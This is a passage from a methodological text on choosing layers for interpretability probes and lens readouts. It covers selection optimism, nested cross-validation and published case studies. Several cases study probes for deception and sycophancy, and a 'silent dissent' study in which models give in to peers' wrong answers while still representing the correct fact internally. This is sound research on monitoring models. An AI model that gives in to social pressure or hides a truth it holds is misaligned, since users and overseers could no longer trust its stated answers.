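Choosing a layer by the content of its readout is useful for finding ideas to test. Someone exploring a transcript for the first time doesn't yet know which word to look for, and the most interesting one might not appear in the readout of a fixed layer. Nanda expects the J-lens to be good at generating hypotheses about a model's behavior but less good at confirming them, with many false positives.

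For example, he and his colleagues studied Qwen3.6-27B and noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" at the line break after a line of verse, followed shortly by "song" or "poem". The same tokens appeared on crossword clues and other ambiguous text, but much less often on Wikipedia articles. They suspected that the tokens reflected computation for identifying the type of text.

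To test this, they chose prompts where the tokens were prominent and steered the model away from those tokens. The model then recognized puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay less often. The prompts were selected for the presence of the tokens, not for the effect of steering, so the selection didn't guarantee this result. Steering at every layer in their band made no difference compared with steering only at the layers where the tokens stood out. Nanda calls the findings preliminary because steering can impair a model in ways unrelated to the concept.

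Sometimes the finding is the depth at which a word appears. Gurnee and colleagues reported that when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached first place in the readout at successively later layers. They found each number's layer by searching the readouts for that number, but their claim is about the order, which this search doesn't determine.

The order of the numbers in a single sum is weak evidence. The last layers show the model's output, so 49 was almost certain to come last, and 21 would appear before 42 half the time by chance. The probability of ten different sums all giving the right order by chance would be about one in 1,000.

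Gurnee and colleagues therefore checked the order with activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another. The replacements affected each step of the calculation at depths that matched those from the J-lens. Nanda found this persuasive partly because the researchers saw the same bands of layers when they estimated the number directions from average differences in activations, without the J-lens. He also notes that neighboring points on the plot are probably several layers apart, so the steps may be less distinct than they look. He tried to reproduce the arithmetic result on Qwen3.6-27B but failed, possibly because of a mistake or because the model is less capable. The order is well supported in Opus 4.5, but it may not hold in other models.

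Gupta and colleagues also used the readout's content to find the layer where the model's processing changes. For multiple-choice questions, they took the first layer where the four top-ranked tokens were A, B, C and D as the point where the model had gathered the options and begun to choose between them. They then replaced the vector at the answer position with one from the same layer of a sentiment prompt. If the replacement is made before that point, the model should still have enough layers left to gather the letters. If it is made after, the answer should be "positive" or "negative".

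The layer chosen from the readouts matched this change in behavior in three of the four models, but not in Llama-3-8B. On multiple-choice questions, most of the answer letters appeared near the top of that model's readout early, but one was sometimes in lowercase. On sentiment prompts, "neutral" stayed near the top although it was not one of the options. Because the rule required exactly the right tokens, it placed the change later than the patching experiment did.

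## Choosing a layer for a trained probe

The labels used to train a linear probe also make it easy to choose a layer. A researcher can train a probe at every layer and keep the one that classifies best. This is still a content-selected readout, but the choice follows a mechanical rule rather than a judgment by eye from ranked lists, so the researcher can rerun the whole search on held-out data and measure how much it inflates the score.

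### Three sets of data

Researchers usually divide the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. They train one probe per layer on the training set, score every probe on the validation set, and pick the layer whose probe scores highest. They then run only that probe on the test set, once, and report its score as the result.

A researcher who scores every layer's probe on the test set and reports the best score, without using a validation set, tends to overstate the probe's accuracy. Each score depends partly on luck with the particular test examples, and the highest score usually belongs to a probe that was lucky. Suppose the probes on twelve layers would each classify 80% of fresh examples correctly. On 200 test examples, each gets 160 right on average, but the best of the twelve gets about 169 if their errors are unrelated. The researcher would then report an accuracy of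 nearly 85% instead of 80%.

A separate test set doesn't help if it contains near-copies of the training examples. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. During development they used only about 100 words and split the examples at random, so the same words appeared in training and testing. For Qwen3-8B, the probe for a word's most frequent letter scored a perfect 1.000 at its best layer, layer 2.

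When the training and test sets shared no words, accuracy on the small pool was 0.358, barely above the 0.309 that comes from always guessing the most common answer. With a vocabulary of 6,000 words and the same kind of split, accuracy was 0.845, compared with 0.256 for guessing the most common answer. These runs also differed in the number of examples and the layers sampled, so the split may not explain the whole change. But Acharya and colleagues attribute the perfect score to memorized words, and layer 2 was where memorizing worked best. No rule for choosing the layer would have caught this, because the validation score was wrong in the same way as the test score.

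### Nested cross-validation

When labelled examples are scarce, setting some aside for testing can leave too few for training. Cross-validation uses every example for both. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts called folds, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been the test fold once. But a researcher who does this for every layer and reports the best layer's average score has used every fold both to choose the layer and to test the probe.

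Nested cross-validation fixes this by choosing the layer again for each test fold, without using that fold:

1. Cut the data into five outer folds, keeping examples that share a word, question or scenario in the same fold.
2. Set the first outer fold aside.
3. Cut the other four-fifths of the data into three inner folds. At each layer, train on two inner folds, score on the third, rotate, and average the three scores.
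4. Pick the layer with the highest inner average.
5. Train a new probe at that layer on all the data outside the first outer fold, and score it once on that fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds and average the five scores.

With twelve layers, this takes 180 probes to choose the layers and five more to score them, compared with 60 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Logistic regression probes train fast enough to make this practical. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports that scoring every layer of a 7B model by ordinary cross-validation took about 30 seconds on one GPU for 5,000 examples.

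The final average describes the procedure rather than a particular layer, because each outer fold may have used a different one. If the five choices are layers 14, 15, 14, 15 and 14, the researcher can name the region around layers 14 and 15 as the best. The score is just as valid if the choices are 6, 22, 14, 30 and 9, but then the researcher shouldn't name a best layer or region. To get one probe for later use, the researcher runs steps 3 and 4 on the complete dataset and trains the probe at the layer they pick.

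The inner loop also has to include anything else the researcher tunes by looking at scores, including the strength of regularization and the way of combining token vectors. Researchers can easily keep test data out of one step but use it in another. For example, a researcher might compute the scaling of the inputs from training data only, then pick the layer that scores highest on the test folds.

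Acharya and colleagues used a three-fold version that takes less compute. They trained each probe on two folds, scored it on the third, and chose the layer for each fold by its scores on the other two. They acknowledge that this is not fully nested. If the folds are A, B and C, the layer for A depends on the scores for B and C, but the probe scored on B was trained on A and C. So A's labels had some influence on which layer was used to score A. The influence is probably small, but measuring it would require a fully nested run.

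### How large the optimism is

If the test set picks the best of m equally good layers, the selection optimism is approximately

`optimism ≈ E_m × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(1 − ρ)`

where p is the layers' true accuracy, n is the number of independent test items, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two layers. E_m is the average value of the largest of m random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.16 for 5 layers, 1.63 for 12, 2.07 for 32 and 2.43 for 80.

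The first square root is the standard error of one layer's accuracy, which is how far luck typically moves it. The second removes the luck that the layers have in common. A test set that happens to be easy raises every layer's score, so it can't help one layer beat another. The calculation for twelve layers at 80% accuracy, 200 items and unrelated errors is

`1.63 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 1.63 × 0.0283 = 0.046`

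| Independent test items | Correlation between layers' errors | Optimism, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Ten times as many items reduces the optimism by about as much as a correlation of 0.9 does. A correlation that high may sound extreme, but neighboring layers share most of their residual stream. It is easier to judge as a count of disagreements. Let d be the share of items that one layer gets right and another gets wrong. Then d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), and the formula becomes

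`optimism ≈ E_m × √(d / 2n)`

Probes on two layers, each 80% accurate on the same 200 items, would disagree on about 64 items if their errors were unrelated and on about six if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. A researcher who has saved the predictions can count the disagreements and estimate how much picking the best layer inflates its measured accuracy, without training another probe.

Examples that share a word provide less information than independent ones, as with the repeated entities in *Silent Dissent*. One of the spelling datasets in *Character Information in Language Models* has 792 examples but only 405 different words, so its effective size is between 405 and 792.

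E_m grows slowly as candidates are added. Trying five kinds of probe at each of 32 layers increases the number of candidates from 32 to 160, but E_m rises only from 2.07 to about 2.7, an increase of about 30%. For the 1,024 attention heads that Robbani searched, E_m would be about 3.2. The formula also assumes that all the candidates are equally good. If one layer is far better than the rest, it will be chosen regardless of luck, and the optimism will be close to zero.

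### What two studies measured

Acharya and colleagues compared the peak score across twelve layers with the score when each fold's layer was chosen using the other folds. Averaged over 16 models, the peak was higher by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. With equal folds, this difference can't be negative, because the overall best layer always does at least as well on a fold as the layer chosen without that fold. Only the size of the difference is informative. The researchers had decided in advance to restate their preliminary results if the difference exceeded 0.03 and was larger in deeper models, but neither condition was met.

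These values fit the formula. Most of the tasks had about 800 examples, and every example was in a test fold once. At 80% accuracy, twelve layers would give an optimism of 2.3 points with unrelated errors and 0.7 points with errors correlated at 0.9. Some probes were also so accurate that chance could hardly raise their accuracy further. In the largest models, accuracy for the last letter reached 0.99 to 1.00 when the prompt included three examples.

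Lee and colleagues trained probes to tell factual from hallucinated answers in three models, using datasets of 4,135, 5,848 and 20,000 examples. Nested cross-validation with five outer and three inner folds changed the AUROC by at most 0.010 compared with ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Because they tested their complete method, which averages the probes from the five best layers, this comparison bounds the effect of layer selection on their reported scores but doesn't measure how much picking a single layer would inflate a score.

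Both studies had hundreds or thousands of test items, and their probes often scored well above chance. Probes at different layers probably gave the same answer on most items. The optimism would be larger with a few dozen hand-written scenarios, or with accuracy near 50%, where scores vary most by chance. It also matters more if the claimed effect is small.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tries to predict whether a model will answer correctly, answer wrongly or refuse, using its hidden state before the first word of the answer. It compares the best probe from 29 layers with the best of four baselines that saw only the question. Kazei points out that choosing from 29 probes but only four baselines would put the best probe slightly ahead even if the hidden state added nothing, so a lead of a couple of points may not mean that it added anything.

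That warning matters for only some of his results. In separating refusals from wrong answers, the probe's lead was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B. Picking the best layer could explain much of the lead in Llama but can't plausibly explain the one in Gemma. Another of his tests covered only 153 obscure questions, about a third of which the model answered correctly. If a probe did no better there than always predicting that the model was wrong, picking the best of 29 layers would add about 7.7 points by luck if the layers' errors were unrelated, and about 2.4 points even if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

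### A plateau with a peak on it

Nested cross-validation gives a fair score, but it doesn't show that the chosen layer is better than the others. If ten layers are about equally good, one of them will still score highest, and it might well be a different one with another sample of prompts.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to predict whether the model's final answer would be correct. To choose a layer, they compared AUROC in the middle of the reasoning, which reduced the influence of problem difficulty early on and of the finished answer at the end. In both models, AUROC formed a broad plateau across the upper-middle layers and peaked at layer 23, at 0.726 for Qwen3-4B (95% interval 0.708 to 0.745) and 0.712 for Qwen3-8B (0.693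 to 0.730). The intervals at the peak overlapped those of most neighboring layers.

It is tempting to read something into the same layer winning twice. But they also computed predictive V-information, which measures how much the layer's vector improves a probe's probabilities:

`V-information = average loss without the vector − average loss with it`

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and each term uses the best predictor that the chosen type of probe allows. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so a badly overconfident probe can still have a good AUROC, whereas V-information penalizes overconfidence. V-information peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one, while AUROC peaked at the same depth in both. Neither result is good evidence about where these models judge their own answers.

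Subhnil and colleagues used layers 23 and 24 for most of their later probes. That is a reasonable use of a plateau, because any layer that worked would do. They chose the layers using only whether the final answer was right. Their main questions concerned the type of failure and the step where the reasoning went wrong, so the choice didn't directly bias the answers to those questions. They disclose that they measured the curve once per model, without trying other random seeds.

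### Different layers, same accuracy

Repeating the layer selection shows how stable it is. In *BLADE*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect when a reasoning model has done enough work to answer correctly, so that the model can stop early. Their method learns which four layers to give the probe, and they ran it ten times on the same data split for each of the same two Qwen3 models.

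The runs mostly chose different layers. Agreement between two runs, measured as the number of layers both chose divided by the number either chose, averaged 0.119 in the 8B model and 0.133 in the 4B model. Two sets of four layers with one in common score 1/7, or 0.143, so pairs of runs shared less than one layer on average. Random sets of four from 36 layers would average about 0.07. Yet validation AUROC hardly changed between runs, at 0.871 ± 0.004 in the 8B model and 0.866 ± 0.003 in the 4B model.

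Fu and colleagues think the information is repeated across many layers, so a probe can work with different sets of them. They warn against treating the chosen layers as uniquely important to the model's reasoning. A paper based on a single run could easily have concluded that the 8B model estimates its progress at four particular layers, and the probe's accuracy would have seemed to confirm it.

The choice of layer still affected the results. They also scored each probe by how much it shortened the model's reasoning, with a penalty for lost accuracy and a score of 0 for leaving the model alone. In the 8B model, the best single layer scored 0.100 and the worst −0.162. Random sets of four layers averaged 0.166, and the set chosen by combining the ten runs scored 0.213. The chosen set had a smaller advantage in the 4B model, where it scored 0.175 and random sets averaged 0.151. Four evenly spaced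 layers scored 0.176. Selecting layers can improve a detector even when the selection reveals little about where in the model the relevant computation happens.

### Two bumps in one curve

A peak can also be uncertain without a plateau, for example when the curve has two separate high regions that reflect different things. The best layer can then jump from one region to the other.

Acharya and colleagues trained probes on the last token of prompts such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is", where the model is about to answer. Probe accuracy rose and fell at about 10% of the model's depth, then rose again past the halfway point. The early rise was similar in models of every size. They suggest that the model copies the word's spelling to the nearby token whether or not it can use that spelling. The later rise appeared when the prompt asked for the letter, and it was much stronger in larger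 models.

In a small model, the early bump can be the higher of the two, so the selected layer may be one of the first few. In a larger model, the selected layer is late. The early signal is present in both, but the late signal is stronger in the larger model, so comparing only the best layers might wrongly suggest that larger models process spelling later. Acharya and colleagues therefore also report the best score in the first quarter and in the second half of the network separately. They read twelve layers in every model, so no model had an advantage from having more layers to choose from.

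### Other measures put the peak elsewhere

A layer can score well merely by carrying information that earlier layers produced. To find where information emerges, a researcher can look at the gain over the previous layer:

`gain(l) = score(l) − score(l − 1)`

The steepest-rise rule in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* is a recent version of this idea. An earlier paper, *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, COLING 2022), compared measures of gain with global accuracy on tasks about sentence structure. The measures of gain gave far more weight to the first layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that the features behind good probe scores were less abstract than the best layers had suggested.

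The spelling probes show the same contrast in current models. Acharya and colleagues measured the signal as accuracy above the best predictor that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length. When they read the last letter from the word itself, in a sentence that didn't ask about it, 73% of the signal was already in the token's embedding, before the first layer. For the first letter, the share was 53% to 56%. Accuracy may peak many layers later, but most of the signal the probe reads there was already in the embedding.

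Selectivity corrects for a different problem, which is that a probe can learn a task by itself if the layer makes words easy to tell apart. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one every time the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so the only way to do well is to memorize words. Then

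`selectivity(l) = accuracy on the real task(l) − accuracy on the control task(l)`

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares probes trained to identify parts of speech from two layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, but probes on the second were substantially more selective, meaning that their accuracy on parts of speech exceeded their accuracy on randomly assigned word labels by a wider margin. Which layer represents parts of speech better depends on whether one considers accuracy or selectivity more important.

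An invented example shows how far apart the three measures can be:

| Layer | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | – | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.84 | **0.14** | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 16 | **0.91** | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.45 | **0.45** |
| 24 | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The probe's accuracy rises most between layers 4 and 8, peaks at layer 16, and depends least on memorized words at layer 20. A detector should use layer 16 or a neighboring layer. Layer 8 better suits a claim about where the model computes the answer, but the researcher didn't probe layers 5 to 7, so the gain can't be assigned to a single layer.

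Only a control that varies from layer to layer can move the peak like this. The question-only baselines that Kazei used are the same for every layer, so subtracting one lowers the whole curve by the same amount and doesn't change which layer is best. These baselines are useful for checking whether the hidden state adds anything beyond what the question alone provides.

Training a probe on random labels can also be a weak test. Lee and colleagues did this and got an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance. If every example's label is random, nothing learned in training can carry over to new examples, so any probe should score 0.5. The result is some evidence against leaks between training and test data, but it can't show how much a probe memorizes. Measuring that requires random labels that repeat across training and test data.

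### Reporting a range and breaking ties

The exact peak is often an accident of the sample, so a report should give every layer within error of the best. Kazei lists the layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation, across folds, of the peak. For predicting correct answers to the 153 obscure questions, this range covers nearly the whole network, and he says that the peak there supports no claim about depth. The test was too small to distinguish the layers, because each of the five folds had about 31 questions and a single question moved a fold's accuracy by more than three points. The wide range therefore doesn't show that the information is present at every layer.

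Checking whether two layers' confidence intervals overlap is a crude way to find the range, because it ignores that the layers are tested on the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong. With 200 items and 80% accuracy, each layer's 95% interval extends 5.5 points either way. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the interval for the difference between the layers extends only 2.5 points either way, so a four-point gap would be significant even though the separate intervals overlap heavily.

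To use this extra precision, the researcher resamples the validation items with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, and rescores every layer on the new sample. After 1,000 repeats, the range includes every layer whose difference from the best layer has a 95% interval that includes zero. Items that share a word or question have to be drawn together. The range will be slightly too narrow because the best layer's lead is partly luck.

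A detector still needs a specific layer, so the researcher should choose a rule for ties before seeing how the layers score. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) use the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, calculated only on training data. For deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. Layers 12 and 13 both scored exactly 1.000, so they used layer 12. They choose layers for steering separately, based on the effect of the steering.

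The rule removes preference from the choice of layer, but it affects what the layer number means. The researchers used layer 20 for recognizing high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy, and they suggest that a model represents more complex behaviors in later layers. Yet layers 19 and 20 are both within 0.004 of the best for deception. If the researchers had taken the latest layer within 0.005 of the best instead of the earliest, they would have chosen layer 20 or later for deception, and much of the contrast might have disappeared. The result supports the narrower claim that deception is already easy to read by layer 11 in their training data. Comparing the three behaviors would require finding the first layer at which each comes within error of its own best.

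The type of probe used to choose the layer also matters. Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer with a difference-of-means probe, whose direction is the difference between the average positive and average negative example, because it is quick to compute. They then used the same layer for logistic regression, which they acknowledge mildly favors the difference-of-means probe when the two are compared.

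Tied scores near perfect also don't show how well the layers will work on other data. At layer 12, most of the deception probes scored above 0.95 on a second dataset that resembled the training data, but none scored above 0.706 on a third, in which the model played characters with a reason to lie. Any of the ten tied layers might have done better on the third dataset, but there is no way to tell which from the training scores. A researcher who expects the data to change should break the tie with a small validation set from a different source, and keep data from another source for the test.

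Averaging several layers avoids having to choose a single one. Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of the five layers with the best cross-validation scores, which were usually consecutive. Over three models and three datasets, the mean AUROC was 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer, 0.941 for the middle layer and 0.918 for a layer picked at random. The gain over the best single layer is tiny, but that layer was picked with hindsight. Someone without enough labels to compare layers could use the middle layer, which scored only about 0.01 lower.

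## When the layer rule reverses a comparison

A layer rule can change which of two things ranks higher, even if every score is correct and nobody has picked a layer whose score peaked by chance. Concepts A and B swapped places this way in the invented table. *Silent Dissent* is an unusually clear published case because it reports its main scores under both the band rule registered for each model and a second band rule.

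### A country that nobody names

Ni and Zou studied whether a language model that adopts a majority's answer also changes how it represents the fact internally, or changes only its output. They used two-step facts, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". They call the middle entity, here Spain, the bridge. With few exceptions, the text doesn't mention the bridge, so any sign of it has to come from the model.

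The model plays one agent in a written conversation and first completes the statement alone. Then up to five other agents, whose lines the researchers wrote, give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. A moderator asks the model to complete the statement again, and the model has given in if it now answers Rome. The wrong answer comes from another true fact, which has its own bridge (here, Italy). The control entity, which no one in the conversation mentions, is the bridge of a third fact in the same category.

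Most of the facts come from TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 such statements. For each model, Ni and Zou kept only the 3% to 9% of statements for which the model could complete each step and the whole statement. They split these facts by bridge, so that no bridge appeared in both the development facts, which they used to choose layers, and the test facts.

They read the residual stream with the J-lens and the logit lens at the token where the second answer begins. As before, each lens's score is hit@100 for the bridge minus hit@100 for the control, averaged over the band. A score of 0.85 means the bridge is among the top 100 tokens 85 percentage points more often than the control.

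### Why the band rule changed

The researchers wrote their original rule, which we can call the strength rule, for Qwen3.5-4B. It puts a layer in the band if the bridge scores at least 0.5 there on development facts that the model answers correctly on its own. It excludes the last layer, where the two lenses are identical.

On Qwen3.6-27B, the strength rule selected only layer 62 of 64, the last layer allowed. Both lenses read the bridge equally well at that layer on the development facts, so testing there whether the J-lens reads more would have been pointless. Before running the test, Ni and Zou wrote a lens-advantage rule. It selects the layers where the J-lens scores at least 0.3 and beats the logit lens by at least 0.25 in development conversations with peers who agree with the model. The rule selected layers 52 to 55.

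Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed the strength rule because its scores stayed too low, but it passed the lens-advantage rule. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the bridge becomes readable under both lenses at once, near the output, so the lens-advantage rule selected no layer. The researchers therefore registered Gemma under the strength rule.

| Model | Rule | Band / layers in model | Agents that gave in | J-lens | Logit lens |
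|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Strength | 23–30 / 32 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Lens advantage | 52–55 / 64 | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | Strength | 32, 34–40 / 42 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Lens advantage | 17–23 / 32 | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The last two columns cover agents that gave in to three peers. In three models, these agents still represented the bridge to the answer they had abandoned. Llama's score is above zero but too small to matter.

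The agents also represented the peers' bridge, which no peer had named. It scored 0.40 and 0.16 in the two Qwen models and 0.21 in Gemma, compared with at most 0.03 when one peer mentioned the wrong answer in passing and the agent kept its own. Ni and Zou don't claim that the agents inferred the bridge from the majority's answer, because in three of the models no agent gave in on a question about a capital, the only category where the answer determines which bridge the peers used.

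### Layer 62 against layers 52 to 55

These are the scores for the agents of Qwen3.6-27B that gave in, with the logit lens at layer 62 worked out by subtraction:

| | Layer 62 (strength rule) | Layers 52–55 (lens-advantage rule) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Logit lens | about 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Difference, with 95% interval | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.28) |

Someone who read layer 62 would conclude that the bridge survives strongly after the agent gives in, and that the logit lens, which needs less compute, is good enough to find it. From layers 52 to 55, they would conclude that the bridge survives much more weakly and that the logit lens misses it completely. Both columns use the same test facts, lenses, cutoff and control.

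The order of the models also changes. With the registered bands, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma are about level, at 0.22 and 0.24. If the strength rule had set the band for both, Qwen3.6-27B would have led by 0.73 to 0.24. The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens is slightly larger in Qwen3.6-27B (0.22) than in Gemma (0.19) with the registered bands, but under the strength rule it would have been much smaller in Qwen3.6-27B (0.06) than in Gemma (0.19).

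This happens because the lenses have the least room to differ in late layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the J-lens becomes the logit lens at the last layer, where its matrix has no later layers to stand in for. Only one layer follows layer 62. If a concept gets easier to read towards the output, a rule that selects for a strong readout will favor late layers, while one that selects for a difference between the lenses will favor earlier ones.

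Which lens does better also depends on the model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tests how well each lens distinguishes "dog" from "cat" when a language model processes patches of a photograph. In one model, the J-lens could do this from the first layer, while the logit lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50. In three Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the J-lens had no comparable early-layer success, and the logit lens did better in the late layers.

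### The other three models

Qwen3.5-4B gives nearly the same result under either rule. The strength rule selects layers 23 to 30, where the J-lens scores 0.85 and beats the logit lens by 0.79. The lens-advantage rule selects layers 23 to 28, where the J-lens scores 0.82 and beats the logit lens by 0.81. The first band includes all six layers of the second, so this agreement is limited evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter. In Qwen3.6-27B, the two bands have no layers in common.

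For Gemma and Llama, the rule that the researchers did not register selects no layers, so there is no second score to compare. The band rule therefore remains unchecked for two of the four models.

Gemma still provides the fairest comparison of the lenses, because the strength rule doesn't take the logit lens into account. The registered prediction was that the J-lens would have no advantage. It had little advantage among agents that kept their answer under pressure, scoring 0.61 against the logit lens's 0.54. Among agents that gave in, the J-lens scored 0.24 and the logit lens 0.05, but the size of this gap depends on which J-lens is used. The main J-lens was computed on the instruction-tuned model itself, and a ready-made one computed on the base model scored only 0.11.

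Llama's 0.03 could have meant that its band was in the wrong place. An extra experiment makes this unlikely. Ni and Zou replaced the agent's own first answer in the conversation with the words "(answer submitted)". In the same layers and with the same lens, the bridge then scored 0.25 in Llama agents that gave in. The change also made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, and its agents that gave in scored 0.43. So the model can work out the bridge again from the question while stating the majority's answer, without copying it from what it said earlier. (The researchers also injected the bridge's direction into the model, an experiment covered in the discussion of interventions.)

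A low score in these bands is weak evidence that an agent has dropped the premise. In one control on the development facts, a coordinator required the agents to state a wrong bridge regardless of their own answers. The original bridge then scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models, although it had scored between 0.48 and 0.79 when the same models answered alone. An agent told what to say may not compute its own answer.

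### The cutoff can change the result too

The choice of 100 as the cutoff matters about as much as the choice of layers. Ni and Zou had planned to use the top ten tokens, but on the development facts for Qwen3.5-4B that cutoff selected no layers, so they moved to the top 100 before any test run. With the registered bands, the J-lens scores for agents that gave in are:

| Cutoff | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma | Llama |
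|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 100 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Top 500 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

A study that counted the top ten would have found silent dissent in one small model, while counting the top 500 would have shown it in all four, with Gemma clearly ahead of Qwen3.6-27B. The score for Qwen3.5-4B falls at the top-500 cutoff because the control's rate rises more than the bridge's. The bridge can't be in the top 500 less often than in the top 100, so the control must be in the top 500 at least 15% of the time.

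Another comparison reverses when the cutoff changes. In Qwen3.6-27B, agents that gave in to the majority score 0.45 times as much as agents whose peers agreed with them with a top-100 cutoff, but 1.09 times as much with a top-500 cutoff. Pressure from the majority therefore appears to weaken the bridge at the first cutoff and leave it intact at the second. Neither number is strong evidence by itself, because the ratio compares different sets of facts and has no interval.

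A researcher can avoid the cutoff by comparing ranks directly. In agents that gave in, the J-lens ranks the bridge above the control by a factor of about 25 in Qwen3.5-4B, 3 in Qwen3.6-27B, 7 in Gemma and 3.5 in Llama. This supports the main claim in every model, including Llama. However, the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens remains only in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama. It disappears in Qwen3.6-27B and becomes a slight disadvantage in Gemma. In both of these models, the logit lens also ranks the bridge above the control, but usually outside the top 100. The J-lens's advantage of 0.22 in Qwen3.6-27B therefore depends on both the band and the cutoff.

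### What the registration settles

Ni and Zou defend the change of rule by pointing to when they made it. They used development facts to choose every band and recorded it in a file before collecting that model's test data. They never edited the files, and they kept the one that listed layer 62. They also measured the lens advantage on agents that had answered alone or whose peers agreed, while the main test used agents that gave in. For the two models with lens-advantage bands, they say, the test measures whether an advantage persists when agents give in, not whether it exists.

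This is a good answer to the suspicion that they chose the band to suit the test results. It also keeps selection optimism out of the test scores, because the researchers didn't use the test facts to choose the band. But it doesn't make 0.22 a neutral comparison of the two lenses, because a band chosen for the J-lens's better performance there will tend to favor the J-lens on similar facts, however honestly the researchers recorded it. Ni and Zou acknowledge this and mark those two results in their table.

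The new rule also changed the check on the readout. Under the strength rule, the peers' bridge had to score at least 0.3 higher when the moderator asked the agent to assume it than when a peer only mentioned it. In Qwen3.6-27B the gap was 0.28. The new rule instead required the first score to be at least three times the second, and the model passed. The registration file records that it would have failed the old check.

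In Qwen3.5-4B, giving in appeared to strengthen the bridge because of a difference in the facts being compared, not because of the layers. Agents that gave in scored 0.85, while agents whose peers agreed scored 0.63. But the facts on which this model gave in already had more readable bridges, with scores 0.22 higher before any peer had spoken. On the same facts, giving in lowered the score to 0.89 of its value with agreeing peers.

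### A probe against the model's own report

The result of a comparison may also depend on the layer where researchers intervene, rather than the layer they read. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of locating a change made to a model's activations. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers, a list of nine numbered sentences. At one layer, they added a vector to the residual stream at every word of one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered, and used a linear probe to identify it from the residual stream at the position where the model answers. Random guessing would pick the right sentence 11% of the time.

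The two columns below differ only in the layer where the vector is injected. In both, the vector is four times as long as a typical activation, and the probe reads layer 24.

| | Injection at layer 6 | Injection at layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.1% | 99.1% |
| Model's own report | 37.7% | 89.6% |
| Gap | 45.4 points | 9.5 points |

The model reports nearly all of what the probe can find when the injection is at layer 0, but when the injection is at layer 6, it appears to hold information that it mostly can't report. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a weak report at one injection layer doesn't show a general inability to locate the change, and their results strongly support this.

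Mixing the columns would produce a third result. If the model's report used its best injection setting while the probe stayed at layer 6, the model would beat the probe by 89.6% to 83.1%. The mismatch would be obvious if both settings were printed together, but it is easy to make by accident when the two figures come from different papers.

The researchers also searched for the best setting for each measure separately. They picked the setting with the best accuracy on two sets of trials, scored it on a third, and rotated the sets. For the model's report, they searched 25 settings, combining five injection layers with five strengths. For the probe, they also varied the layer it read, using every fourth layer and the last one, provided the layer came after the injection. This made 275 settings. Scoring on separate trials removes most of the luck from a wide search, but the probe still benefits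 from having more layers to try. The probe also had the advantage of training on 288 labelled trials at a time, while the model saw no examples.

For their main result, Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 0 at every stage of training. They chose this setting after looking at the search, in which it gave the finished model its best reports. With the injection there, the probe already scored 98.3% early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, while the model's report was at chance. Using a single setting makes the stages comparable, but this one necessarily favors the finished model's reports, and an earlier version might have reported better with the injection somewhere else.

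### Giving each side the same search

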